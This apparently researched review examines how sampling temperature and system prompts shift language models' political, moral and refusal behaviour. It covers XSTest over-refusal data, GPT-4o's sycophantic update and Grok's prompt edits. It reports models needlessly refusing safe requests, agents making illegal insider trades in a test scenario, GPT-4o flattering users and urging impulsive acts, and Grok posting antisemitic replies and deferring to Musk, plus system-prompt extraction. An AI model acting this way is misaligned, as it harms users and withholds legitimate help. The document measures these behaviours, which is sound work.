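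In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave seven models political tests in ten wordings at a fixed temperature of 0.7. Differences between models explained more than 90 percent of the variance in scores, while wording explained less than 2 percent. This is compatible with Kamal and colleagues' finding about wording. They compared wordings within one model, where even a modest shift can be significant, while Sakhawat and colleagues compared such shifts with the much larger differences between models.

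### How an average can hide changed answers

Suppose a test has ten items, each scored +1 for agreeing and −1 for disagreeing. At T = 1, a model agrees with five of the items with probability 0.9 each and disagrees with the other five with the same probability. Under greedy decoding it always gives its more likely answer, so its average score is 0. At T = 1 the expected average is also 0, because the first five items contribute +0.8 each and the other five −0.8 each. But on average one answer in ten now differs from the greedy answer, and these changes cancel in the expected score, as they can in an overall refusal rate.

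If the model leans toward agreeing with all ten items, the departures no longer cancel out, and the expected average falls from 1.0 to 0.8. The model looks more moderate at the higher temperature, although its logits have not changed.

Greedy decoding produces the opposite error by making a slight leaning look firm. The table shows how often a model would agree with each of two statements at different temperatures, if it agrees with them 55 and 90 percent of the time at T = 1.

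| Temperature | Slight leaning | Strong leaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 99% |
| 1 | 55% | 90% |
| 2 | 52.5% | 75% |

*The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025), a test of utilitarian dilemmas, samples its answers because the second most likely token might start a completely different answer. In the simulated opinion surveys in *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), answers to several questions collapsed onto a single option at low temperatures and spread out at higher ones. Higher temperatures also changed how many answers were unusable, so choosing a temperature was a compromise. The broad conclusions about how well the models represented people held at every setting.

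Rating scales behave in the same way. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, used the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, whose 30 questions ask for a rating from 0 to 5 on matters such as harm, fairness and loyalty. For models that reveal their token probabilities, they calculated the average rating at any temperature directly:

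μ(T) = Σ n · p_n(T), for n = 0 to 5

Here p_n(T) is the probability of the digit n at temperature T. As T rises, the six probabilities become more equal and the average for every question moves towards 2.5. In five OpenAI models from the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 series, the ratings became much less repeatable as temperature rose, while the differences between the characters the models played changed less. Models also vary by different amounts at the same temperature. At T = 0.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the steadiest of the 15 models in the main experiment, was about 33 times as repeatable as the least steady.

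### Why greedy decoding can make wording matter more

Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) found in *Navigating the digital spectrum* that using greedy decoding to remove randomness from a political test can make the result depend more on the wording of the prompt. They gave the Political Compass to Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models in 300 combinations of language, phrasing, answer format and option order. They read the probabilities of the four options rather than sampling answers, so they could calculate the scores for any temperature from 0 to 2.

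Their analysis splits the variance of a score C into two parts, where s is one version of the prompt:

Var(C) = E[Var(C | s)] + Var(E[C | s])

The first term is the variation between repeated answers to the same prompt. The second is the variation between the average scores for different prompts.

A model might agree with a questionnaire item 55 percent of the time under one wording and 45 percent under another. If agreement is scored +1 and disagreement −1, the average at temperature 1 is +0.1 for the first wording and −0.1 for the second, so nearly all the variance (0.99 of a total of 1) comes from differences between repeated answers to the same wording. At temperature 0 (greedy decoding), the model always agrees with the first wording and always disagrees with the second. The total variance is still 1, but all of it comes from the wording. Someone who used only one wording at temperature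 0 would get the same answer every time and could easily mistake it for a settled view.

In the four largest models, total variation stayed about flat as temperature changed, but lower temperatures tended to shift its source from differences between repeated answers to differences in prompt wording. Debevc and colleagues write that greedy decoding "hides uncertainty inside prompt dependence". The shift was steep in the Qwen models and slight in the Gemma models, so a temperature setting that distorts one family's scores may barely affect another's.

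The models also answered as people from different corners of the political compass. The distance between these personas' scores shrank steadily as temperature rose, in all four models and on both axes. A test at a high temperature would therefore understate how far a prompt can move a model's scores.

A score near the centre is therefore hard to interpret, because it can come from moderate answers, strong answers that cancel out, or noise. The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, scored near the centre whichever persona it had, and with no persona its preferred answers pointed left and libertarian on half the items, as chance would produce. Debevc and colleagues had balanced the order of the options. In the standard order, a model that always picked the first option would score +4.36 on the social axis and look clearly authoritarian.

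### Simulated surveys and other moral tests

Larger experiments on simulated survey respondents also found no large effect of temperature on overall scores. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026), in *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, had nine open-weight models simulate 1,991 Chilean adults who had each made 20 choices between pairs of policies. At all three temperatures tested, each model matched between 51.0 and 57.1 percent of the real people's choices, so temperature could have changed a model's score by at most about six points. Swapping the order of the two policies changed between 17 and 31 percent of the choices in the three models given this test. Adding "extreme left" and "extreme right" to the ends of a numbered political scale changed 28 percent of one model's choices.

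Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, generated 32 million answers to American and German political surveys with ten open-weight models. They compared greedy decoding with each model's default temperature and found no clear pattern in which setting better matched the answers of real respondents. The method for obtaining an answer mattered far more. On a survey about the 2017 German election, restricting the model to the listed options, instead of reading the probabilities of its first token, raised a measure of accuracy by 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1.

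Temperature also had limited influence in two smaller checks. One, in *EMNLP* (2025), measured the personality and moral-development scores of models acting as teachers. The other, in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), found that one Llama model's rankings of countries were nearly unchanged from T = 0 to T = 1, with the largest drift at T = 0.

These results are reasonable evidence that varying the temperature between 0 and 1 has fairly little effect on the aggregate scores of many open models. They are much weaker evidence about individual answers, because agreement rates and rankings are averages in which changes can cancel out, as in the ten-item example.

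### A dilemma in which temperature changed the outcome

The clearest contrary result comes from *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026), which placed seven models in a simulated workplace where an AI agent could make an illegal trade on inside information. The test measured only this one decision, so there were no other items to cancel out a change. Each model went through the scenario 300 times at each of eleven temperatures from 0 to 1.

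DeepSeek V3.1 made the illegal trade in 5.3 percent of runs at T = 0, in 53.3 percent at T = 0.6, and less often at higher temperatures. Qwen3 235B's rate rose from 1.7 percent to about 30 percent at T = 0.7 and above, with more than half of the rise before T = 0.3. Mistral Small 3.2 made the trade in 59 to 76 percent of runs, slightly less often at higher temperatures. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B stayed at or near zero throughout.

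DeepSeek V3.1 rarely traded illegally under greedy decoding but did so about half the time at T = 0.6, so a tester who used only greedy decoding would have underestimated the illegal trading in a deployment at that temperature. The decline at higher temperatures also shows that an agent's decision does not behave like a choice between two single-token options, in which the less likely option would only become more common as temperature rose, up to a limit of one half. An agent writes a longer message before it acts, and an early change in wording can lead to a different decision.

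The zeros are harder to interpret. Libert and colleagues point out that the scenario was already public, so the three models might have learned to recognise it rather than to avoid such trades in general. Greedy decoding did not make the other models' results repeatable. Their rates varied by 3 to 10 percentage points across six repeats of 300 runs at the same temperature, and lowering the temperature did not reduce the variation.

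Even in this dilemma, wording could matter more than temperature. Libert and colleagues held the temperature at 0.7 and changed the names, formatting and phrasing, but not the decision itself. Llama 3.3 70B's rate of illegal trades ranged from 0 to 88.7 percent across the versions, whereas changing the temperature moved DeepSeek V3.1's rate by 48 points.

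## Default system prompts that make a model refuse more or flatter less

A system prompt changes a model's logits, so developers have used it to adjust a model's behavior without retraining. Meta released Llama 2 in 2023 with a prompt meant to keep it safe, and OpenAI rewrote ChatGPT's prompt in 2025 to stop GPT-4o from flattering people. Neither prompt assigned the model a political or moral viewpoint.

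### Llama 2 with and without its safety prompt

Meta's default prompt for Llama 2 appears in a template on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Among other things, it told the model to be helpful "while being safe" and to avoid harmful, unethical, toxic or illegal content. Users soon complained that the model refused harmless requests. The 2023 commentary *Llama We Doing This Again?* called Meta's claim of a 0.05 percent false refusal rate plainly untrue.

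Meta then withdrew the default. It recommended removing the prompt to reduce false refusals and named "overly broad instructions to be cautious" as one possible cause of them, according to a copy of its notice on the Chinese code-hosting site OpenI. Meta kept the prompt as an optional example and advised deployers to keep using separate safety classifiers.

Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of the default system prompt using *XSTest*, a set of 250 safe questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill someone in a video game, and 200 unsafe ones. They gave all of them to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 under greedy decoding, with and without the prompt, and classified the answers by hand.

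With Meta's system prompt, the model fully refused 38 percent of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6 percent. Without it, the model fully refused 14 percent and partly refused 15.6 percent. The prompt made almost no difference on the unsafe questions, where the model fully refused 97.5 percent without it and 99.5 percent with it, and partly refused the rest. In total, the prompt added 60 full refusals of safe questions and four of unsafe ones.

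Without the system prompt, the model still fully refused 60 percent of the questions about violence in a safe setting such as a game or a film, down from 96 percent, and these remaining refusals came from its weights.

The same kind of prompt gave a much better trade-off between refusing unsafe questions and answering safe ones in Mistral 7B, which its developer had left unmoderated. Without a system prompt, the model fully complied with 64 percent of the unsafe questions. A guardrail prompt cut this to 3.5 percent but raised full or partial refusals of safe questions from 1.6 to 18.8 percent.

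Meta has since reversed its advice. For Llama 4, its *Model Cards & Prompt formats* suggests a system prompt meant to reduce false refusals and "preachy" language. The prompt tells the model never to lecture people to be nicer, to avoid phrases such as "it's important to", and not to refuse political prompts. Deployers have to add the prompt themselves, and Meta doesn't report refusal rates with and without it.

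### Better judgement or more refusals

A safety prompt could help a model recognise harmful requests that it would otherwise miss, or the model might already recognise them and the prompt might only make it readier to refuse anything. Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested both possibilities in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, using eight open chat models with about 7 billion weights each.

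The researchers used 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions, written in pairs around the same verb, such as how to construct a false narrative and how to construct a sturdy bridge. For each question, they recorded the list of numbers from which the model computes the logits for its first word, called the *hidden state* at the last input token. They then reduced each list to two dimensions and plotted each question as a point.

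Even without a safety prompt, a straight line separated most of the harmful questions from the harmless ones. Adding any of three safety prompts did not noticeably widen the gap, but it pushed both groups in similar directions, usually towards the region where the models refused more often. This supports the second explanation, although the finding about the gap relies on looking at plots of small models from 2023.

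A system prompt that makes a model more likely to refuse every request can still be useful if the model is already much more likely to refuse harmful questions than harmless ones. With Llama 2's default prompt, one version of OpenChat 3.5 complied with 3 percent of harmful questions, down from 58 percent without a prompt, while its refusals of harmless questions rose only from 0 to 1 percent. The same prompt didn't help the small Llama 2 model, which complied with no harmful questions with or without it, and its refusals of harmless questions rose from 4 to 21 percent.

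How many needless refusals a prompt seems to cause also depends on the harmless questions used to test it. Zheng and colleagues found none when they tested the first version of Mistral 7B with Mistral's own safety prompt, but on XSTest the same prompt had raised the model's refusals of safe questions by 17 points. Zheng's harmless questions, such as how to build a bridge, do not sound dangerous, so they are a weak test for needless refusals.

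Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, put numbers on the distinction with signal detection theory, a method for separating how well someone tells two things apart from how readily they raise the alarm. It uses two quantities:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses, and F is the share of safe requests that it refuses. The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A higher d′ means refusals separate unsafe from safe requests better. A lower c means the model refuses more of both kinds of request.

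The researchers wrote 72 system prompts covering eight priorities, such as answering directly or refusing harm, at three levels of detail. They then gave 13 models the same requests under different prompts. Differences between models explained most of the variation in d′, while the prompt's priority affected c much more than d′. The average c was 0.55 under prompts that favoured answering and 0.30 under prompts that favoured refusing, and all 13 models shifted in the same direction.

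For a model with a d′ of 2.4, that shift would raise refusals of unsafe requests from about 74 to 82 percent and refusals of safe ones from about 4 to 7 percent. As prompts became more detailed, c fell steadily, but the models did not get better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones. Average d′ was 2.36 for vague prompts and 2.41 for the most explicit ones, a difference that could easily be chance.

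The evidence is strongest for the ten open-weight models, which answered 850 requests under each prompt. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered only 28 to 30, so their individual scores are rough. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, judged the answers, and a human who checked 105 answers from those three models agreed with only 69 percent of its final labels. The main pattern still held when Gupta and Tanwisuth restricted all 13 models to the same 28 requests.

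### Needless refusals in newer models

*PsychoSafe* (2026) tested a safety prompt on XSTest using Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, without changing the model's weights. The table compares the result with those for the two models from 2023, counting full and partial refusals together. The d′ values are calculated from the refusal rates using the formula above.

| Model | Prompt | Safe requests refused | Unsafe requests refused | d′ |
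|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | none | 29.6% | 100% | undefined |
| Llama 2 70B | Meta's default | 59.6% | 100% | undefined |
| Mistral 7B | none | 1.6% | 36.0% | 1.8 |
| Mistral 7B | guardrail | 18.8% | 96.5% | 2.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | none | 13.2% | 59.0% | 1.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | PsychoSafe | 24.0% | 78.5% | 1.5 |

Qwen fits the view that a safety prompt mostly makes a model more likely to refuse. Mistral fits it less well, because its d′, which measures how well a model distinguishes safe requests from unsafe ones, rose by 0.9. Part of that rise could be an error, because the formula for d′ assumes that safe and unsafe requests are equally spread out along the scale, and they may not be. Still, a safety prompt may sometimes improve discrimination, especially in a model with little safety training.

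*PsychoSafe* also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, which gave a different result from prompting. The fine-tuned model refused 3.6 to 9.2 percent of the safe requests across the three system-prompt settings, less than the original model refused with no system prompt.

OpenAI's models also refuse more harmless requests when given a safety prompt. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested 100 benign but sensitive queries and found that outright refusals rose from 2.3 to 13.3 percent in GPT-5.2 and from 4.7 to 11.7 percent in the open-weight GPT-oss-20b. But the same prompt reduced compliance with harmful requests whose purpose the models had to infer from a long text. In speech models, *AOR-Bench* (2026) found that safety prompts generally raised needless refusals and helpfulness prompts tended to lower them, though one model, MiMo-Audio, barely changed.

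A system prompt can also make a model refuse less. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B on legal requests that it tended to refuse because they described crimes. A short system prompt halved the refusal rate. A prompt stating that the user had authorization mostly removed disclaimers and had only a moderate effect on refusals.

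In *RefusalBench*, Amazon Nova Pro refused none of 36 biology prompts, a third of them benign, when it had no system prompt. It refused 86.7 percent when a system prompt told it to decline anything that could plausibly help develop harmful biological agents and ended "When in doubt, refuse." Even if it refused every riskier request, it must also have refused at least 60 percent of the benign ones to reach that rate. The same instruction raised Mistral Large 3's refusal rate from 0 to 35.6 percent.

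Claude Opus 4.7 refused between 94 and 100 percent of requests, whatever the system prompt. Anthropic's API returned most of the Claude refusals as filtered content, and *RefusalBench* attributes this consistency to a filter that acts before the model does. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused more benign requests when the system prompt said the user was a credentialed researcher, 62 percent instead of 42.

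### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 24 and 25, 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update changed the model's weights. In one stage of training, a model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, which can favour agreeable answers, and had also changed how the model handled memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

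None of OpenAI's pre-launch evaluations tracked sycophancy. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said that the behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and launched the update.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had decided GPT-4o's behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt as a stopgap to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the model's previous weights, which took about 24 hours.

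Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI employee Aidan McLaughlin as writing at the time that the company had "originally launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects" and had found a fix. A leaked copy of the earlier prompt contained an instruction to adapt to the user's tone and preference as the conversation went on. According to Fortune (2025), a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompts from before and after the fix.

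Both explanations could be true, since a model trained to please might respond especially strongly to an instruction to match the user. OpenAI restored the old weights after changing the prompt, which suggests that the prompt change was not enough, although caution alone could explain the decision. Measuring how much the weights and the prompt each contributed would require running the old and new weights under both prompts and comparing the flattery in all four combinations. OpenAI's account doesn't include this comparison, and the leaked text shows only that the wording changed.

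In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to refine both training and system prompts. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) later said that system prompts have "a more limited impact" on outputs than changes in post-training. For GPT-5, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. On its test, where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the fast version of GPT-5 0.052 and the reasoning version 0.040. In early live traffic, the fast version was sycophantic 69 percent less often than GPT-4o for free users and 75 percent less often for paying users.

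Those figures compare different models, so the new reward signal may not be the only cause of the improvement. The card also doesn't report scores for GPT-4o with and without the prompt patch. The claim that prompts have less impact is doubtful as a general rule, given how much one paragraph changed Nova Pro's refusals. It is more plausible for flattery, which can show up in any conversation and is harder to define in an instruction than refusal is.

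### Who a prompt patch reaches

A prompt patch is quick to deploy and easy to reverse. OpenAI deployed one overnight, and xAI has edited Grok's prompt to change the chatbot's political answers. But a patch affects only the products that include it. API calls don't include ChatGPT's system prompt, so a deployer using the same flattering weights through the API would have needed to write its own correction. If the flattery had come entirely from ChatGPT's prompt, that deployer would never have had the problem.

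Deployers cannot always tell whether a change in behavior comes from the system prompt or the weights. When OpenAI announced that it was making GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier" in ChatGPT, a developer about to launch a product asked in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, whether the change would also reach the API. It could have if OpenAI had changed weights shared by ChatGPT and the API, but not if it had changed only ChatGPT's prompt.

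Some developers offer API customers a system prompt to copy. Google Cloud's *System instructions for safety* has a template that includes instructions to avoid detailed descriptions of deaths, tragedies and disasters, and a fixed sentence for refusing. If a company used this template for a history tutor, the tutor could refuse questions about the First World War, much as Llama 2 refused to discuss Hitler with its default prompt.

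## Grok's political answers under successive system prompts

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. People can use it in its own app or tag it in a post on X, xAI's social network, to get a public reply. Musk has promoted it as an alternative to chatbots he considers left-leaning. During 2025, xAI repeatedly made politically relevant edits to Grok's system prompt, and the answers changed within days or even hours. But xAI also replaced the model that summer, so a change in Grok's answers after an edit could have come from the prompt, the weights or both.

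### Two edits that xAI disowned

In February 2025, users asked Grok 3 who spread the most misinformation on X and told it to show the instructions it was following. One instruction was to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, confirmed the edit and, according to Fortune (2025), said an employee had made it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". In posts that Czopek (2025) collected for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, he added that Musk was not involved and that xAI reverted the edit once users pointed it out.

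The instruction only partly worked. In an archived conversation that Euronews (2025) examined, Grok disclosed the instruction and still called Musk "a notable contender" for the biggest spreader of disinformation. After xAI removed the instruction, Euronews found that Grok simply answered "Elon Musk".

On May 14, 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, an unfounded claim about attacks on white farmers, in replies to unrelated questions. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that these included questions about a baseball player's salary, HBO Max's name change and cuts to Medicaid. The replies stopped within a few hours.

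In a statement that VentureBeat reprinted, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" made to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning. The change directed Grok to "provide a specific response on a political topic". xAI said it had bypassed the usual review, but did not name the person responsible or quote the edit. Grok gave one user what it presented as the edited text, but Platformer warns that chatbots can invent such text.

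The system prompt comes before every question, so an instruction about South Africa can also affect an answer about baseball. The effect is usually very small, but in this case it was large enough that Grok changed the subject to South Africa.

xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, to add checks on prompt changes, and to have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock. That same week, Grok wrote that it was "skeptical" of the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust. The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had not clarified whether the same edit was responsible.

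### The "politically incorrect" instruction and the antisemitic posts

In June, Grok told a user that right-wing political violence in the United States "tends to be more deadly", a claim that several studies support. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. He also asked X users for "politically incorrect" facts to train Grok on. Many of the replies were false, including a claim that second-hand smoke isn't real. Musk was therefore planning to change the weights at about the time xAI changed the prompt.

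Grok's system prompt changed over the weekend of July 4. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that the May version had already warned Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media. The July version told it to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as the claims were well substantiated.

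On July 8, Grok posted a series of antisemitic replies on X. It linked Jewish surnames to "anti-white" activism, and when a user asked which historical figure could best deal with the problem, it named Adolf Hitler. It also called itself "MechaHitler", the name of a video game character, and later described this as "pure satire", according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). xAI temporarily took the bot offline and removed the permission to be politically incorrect from Grok 3's prompt. On July 9 it replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4, as it had planned before the incident.

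Many people assumed that the new permission had caused the posts. The programmer Simon Willison first made the same guess, based on the prompts xAI had published. Two days later, xAI blamed three other lines. Willison, in *14 posts tagged "grok"*, quotes them from the company's account:

- A statement that Grok is blunt and "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct"
- An instruction to pick up a post's tone, context and language and match them in the reply
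- An instruction to reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging.

xAI identified the lines through *ablations*, experiments that remove one part of a system at a time and check whether the behaviour goes away. The line about offending people did not appear in the history of the prompts xAI had published. Outsiders who studied the public files were therefore looking for the cause in the wrong text.

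The company also said that, because the prompt included an instruction to match the tone of a post, Grok replied hatefully on X when earlier posts in a thread were hateful. A tester who asked Grok one neutral question under the same prompt might have seen nothing wrong.

Musk gave a different explanation on July 9, writing that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please". This compliance could come from the model's weights, as OpenAI concluded about much of GPT-4o's flattery. It could also come from an instruction to match the user's tone, so the two explanations are compatible.

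Willison relays the programmer Ian Bicking's objection that it is "very credulous" to blame a prompt update, because a small prompt change can't push other models into racism and Nazism. Bicking's claim about other models is stronger than the evidence for it, but his reasoning is sound. xAI's ablations are evidence that the lines were necessary for the posts, but they don't establish that the same lines would produce such posts from a model with stronger safety training. To separate the effect of the prompt from that of the model's training, xAI would have to run the July prompt on other models as well as Grok.

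### Why Grok 4 searched for Musk's opinions

Within days of Grok 4's release, users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's views before answering controversial questions. When a user asked it to say in one word whom it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, Grok 4 searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and cited his stance in its reasoning. It did the same for questions about abortion and immigration, but not for an uncontroversial question about the best type of mango.

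The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) points out that no instruction in the system prompt told Grok 4 to search for Musk's views. The prompt asked for sources representing all parties on contentious topics. Grok 4 also gave a longer answer, with a range of sources and tables of arguments for and against, when the user's question began "Who should one" instead of "Who do you".

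On July 15, xAI said that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions but that xAI had made it, so it searched for what xAI or Musk had said. xAI traced another problem to web search. Grok had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web and found the posts about "MechaHitler".

These explanations involve the model's reasoning and its tools, but xAI's immediate fix was to change the system prompt. It added an instruction that responses "must stem from your independent analysis", not from the stated beliefs of past Grok, Musk or xAI. It also told the model to distrust third-party sources and avoid searching when answering questions about Grok's own identity. A developer's comment in the prompt noted that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works".

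Because of these searches, a new post by Musk about immigration could change Grok 4's answer the same day, even if xAI had changed nothing.

### Forty-one survey questions under old prompts

In September 2025, The New York Times published the closest thing to an experiment on these edits. Its reporters took 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research organisation at the University of Chicago. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes how they put the questions to Grok through the API with the system prompts xAI had used at different dates. They could do this because the old prompts were available as text.

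When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer "without neutral statistics" under the May 16 prompt. Under the July 6 prompt, which included the instruction about politically incorrect claims, it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents.

By July 11, Grok's answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, mostly on government and the economy. FlowingData, a blog about data graphics, reports that about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. The July 11 prompt included an instruction to "not blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media", which might affect answers about taxes more than answers about abortion.

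According to heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"*, Grok's answers had grown more conservative since May, but jumped to the left in the first update after the antisemitic posts. The jump is consistent with the removal of the instruction that allowed politically incorrect answers. xAI reversed the update within days, and on July 15 it brought back an earlier prompt that again allowed such answers.

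The count of questions is fairly weak evidence that Grok's answers moved to the right overall. Of the 41 questions, more than half (at least 21) moved right and a third (about 14) moved left. If each question that moved were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 21 to 14 would occur by chance about 31 percent of the time. Even if every remaining question had moved right, a split at least as uneven as the resulting 27 to 14 would occur about 6 percent of the time. This calculation ignores how far each answer moved and treats the questions as independent. The Times collected thousands of answers, according to New England Public Media (2025), so it had better evidence about individual questions than the count provides. The division by subject is also harder to attribute to chance than the overall count.

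The conclusions this experiment supports about prompts depend on which model the Times used, and The Decoder, FlowingData and heise online don't specify whether it was Grok 3, Grok 4 or both. If reporters ran every old prompt on one model, the weights stayed fixed, so the prompts caused the differences, apart from sampling noise. The results would then show how that model responds to old prompts, which could differ from what people on X saw at the time.

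If the Times instead tested each prompt on the model in use at the time, the model also changed between the July 8 and July 11 prompts, because Grok 4 was released on July 9. Either the new prompt or the new weights could then explain, for example, why Grok's answer on the number of genders went from "potentially infinite" on July 8 to two on July 11, when it dismissed the earlier view as "subjective fluff".

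According to The Decoder, reporters recreated older behaviour by applying old prompts. This fits better with the use of a single model, but doesn't prove it. The comparison between May 16 and July 6 is more reliable because both dates precede Grok 4, though xAI could still have updated Grok 3 without changing its name.

The Times also tested "Unprompted Grok", a version for businesses that runs without the consumer prompt. Its answers to the same questions were much more neutral, and similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. If it had the same weights as the prompted version, this is the most direct evidence in the analysis that the prompt gave the public Grok much of its slant. The Decoder concludes that the slant came from deliberate editorial choices, but the answers alone can't establish that. Comparing outputs can show that the prompt was a cause, but not what xAI intended by each line.

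Musk's public complaints are better evidence of intent. When Grok named "misinformation and disinformation" as the greatest threat to Western civilization, Musk promised to "fix that by morning". Grok's new answer was "low fertility rates", a longstanding concern of his. An overnight fix would almost certainly have to be a prompt change, because retraining and testing a large model usually takes longer.

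### Edited prompts on a known model

An experiment on Grok 4 avoids the uncertainty about the weights. In *Don't Change My View*, Kröger and Barkett (2025) made ideological edits to the system prompt that xAI used for Grok 4 and tested whether they could detect the edits from the answers alone.

Kröger and Barkett asked five general questions meant to draw out a political, social or religious outlook, and collected several answers to each under the original and the edited prompt. They used software to turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then averaged the lists for each prompt and measured how similar the two averages were.

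Answers vary from run to run, so two averages will differ a little even if the prompts are identical. To allow for this, the test pools the answers to each question, shuffles them into two random groups, and measures the similarity again. After many shuffles,

p = (shuffles at most as similar as the real groups) / (all shuffles)

A small p means that random grouping rarely produces a difference this large. Kröger and Barkett reported a changed prompt whenever p was below 0.05.

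The test detected all 37 edited prompts and raised no false alarms on 13 pairs with identical prompts. With only 13 pairs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21 percent, at the usual 95 percent standard. The detections are clearer evidence that ideological edits to Grok 4's prompt reliably changed its answers, since the same model answered both times.

The test doesn't measure the direction of a change or whether it matters. An edit that made Grok wordier could trigger a detection as easily as one that moved its answers to the right. The number of detections therefore can't be compared with the Times's count of questions on which Grok's answers moved right or left.

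System prompts also shift other models' political answers. In another experiment, Kröger and Barkett gave models prompts that made them believers in a conspiracy theory and told them not to mention it. They detected all 62 such prompts in GPT-4o and 61 of 62 in Claude Sonnet 4 by asking general political questions that never referred to the theory. Bicking's objection concerned praise for Hitler, which is much more extreme than a measurable shift in political answers.

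### The change from Grok 3 to Grok 4.3

In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) compared two Grok releases rather than two system prompts. Timoneda, a political scientist at Purdue University, held scripted conversations with Grok 3 in February 2026 and repeated them with Grok 4.3 in July.

In each conversation, a simulated user revealed a political identity over several turns, then asked whether abortion should be legal and pressed twice for a direct answer. The five identities ranged from strongly liberal to strongly conservative, and each was used in 50 conversations. GPT-5.5 separated refusals from answers that took a position, and scored those answers from 0 (abortion illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

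Grok 3 rarely took a position until it was pressed a second time. It then answered 56 percent of strongly liberal users and 68 percent of moderately liberal ones, but few conservatives. Grok 4.3 took positions earlier and answered more conservatives, including 62 percent of moderate conservatives by the second time it was pressed. The table gives the average scores for answers in which the model took a position.

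| User's identity | Grok 3 | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly liberal | 9.2 | 3.9 to 4.7, depending on the turn |
| Moderately conservative | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| Strongly conservative | 0 (two answers) | 0.8 |

Grok 3 leaned towards whichever side the user was on. Grok 4.3 still gave conservatives restrictive answers but no longer gave liberals permissive ones. Timoneda describes Grok 4.3 as significantly more conservative because of this change in its answers to liberals. Moderate conservatives received somewhat less restrictive answers than before. Some of the averages are based on few answers, and they come from different points in the conversation because Grok 3 mostly did not answer until the user pressed it a second time.

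A single average would have hidden nearly all of this, because Grok 3 averages 5.10 and Grok 4.3 averages 4.72 when each refusal is scored as a neutral 5. A questionnaire without the opening small talk would also have hidden it, because Grok 4.3 refused to take a position on abortion 98 percent of the time when Timoneda's simulated user revealed no identity.

Timoneda used xAI's API for Grok 4.3, so edits to Grok's public prompt are unlikely to explain the change in its behaviour. New weights are the obvious explanation, but Timoneda left the decoding settings at their defaults, which xAI could have changed. xAI could also have changed a filter or hidden instructions on its servers. Timoneda concludes that the data show a change in Grok's behaviour but not its cause, and that outsiders can't observe whether xAI intended it.

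No one outside xAI can now run the follow-up experiment, because Grok 3 is no longer available to query. The comparison exists only because Timoneda had saved the February conversations. The Times could test a prompt from May in September by pasting in its text, but outsiders can't do this with a closed model that has been withdrawn. Independent replication would have been especially useful because Timoneda had not preregistered the February conversations and only one judge scored the comparison.

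### How far the published prompts can be trusted

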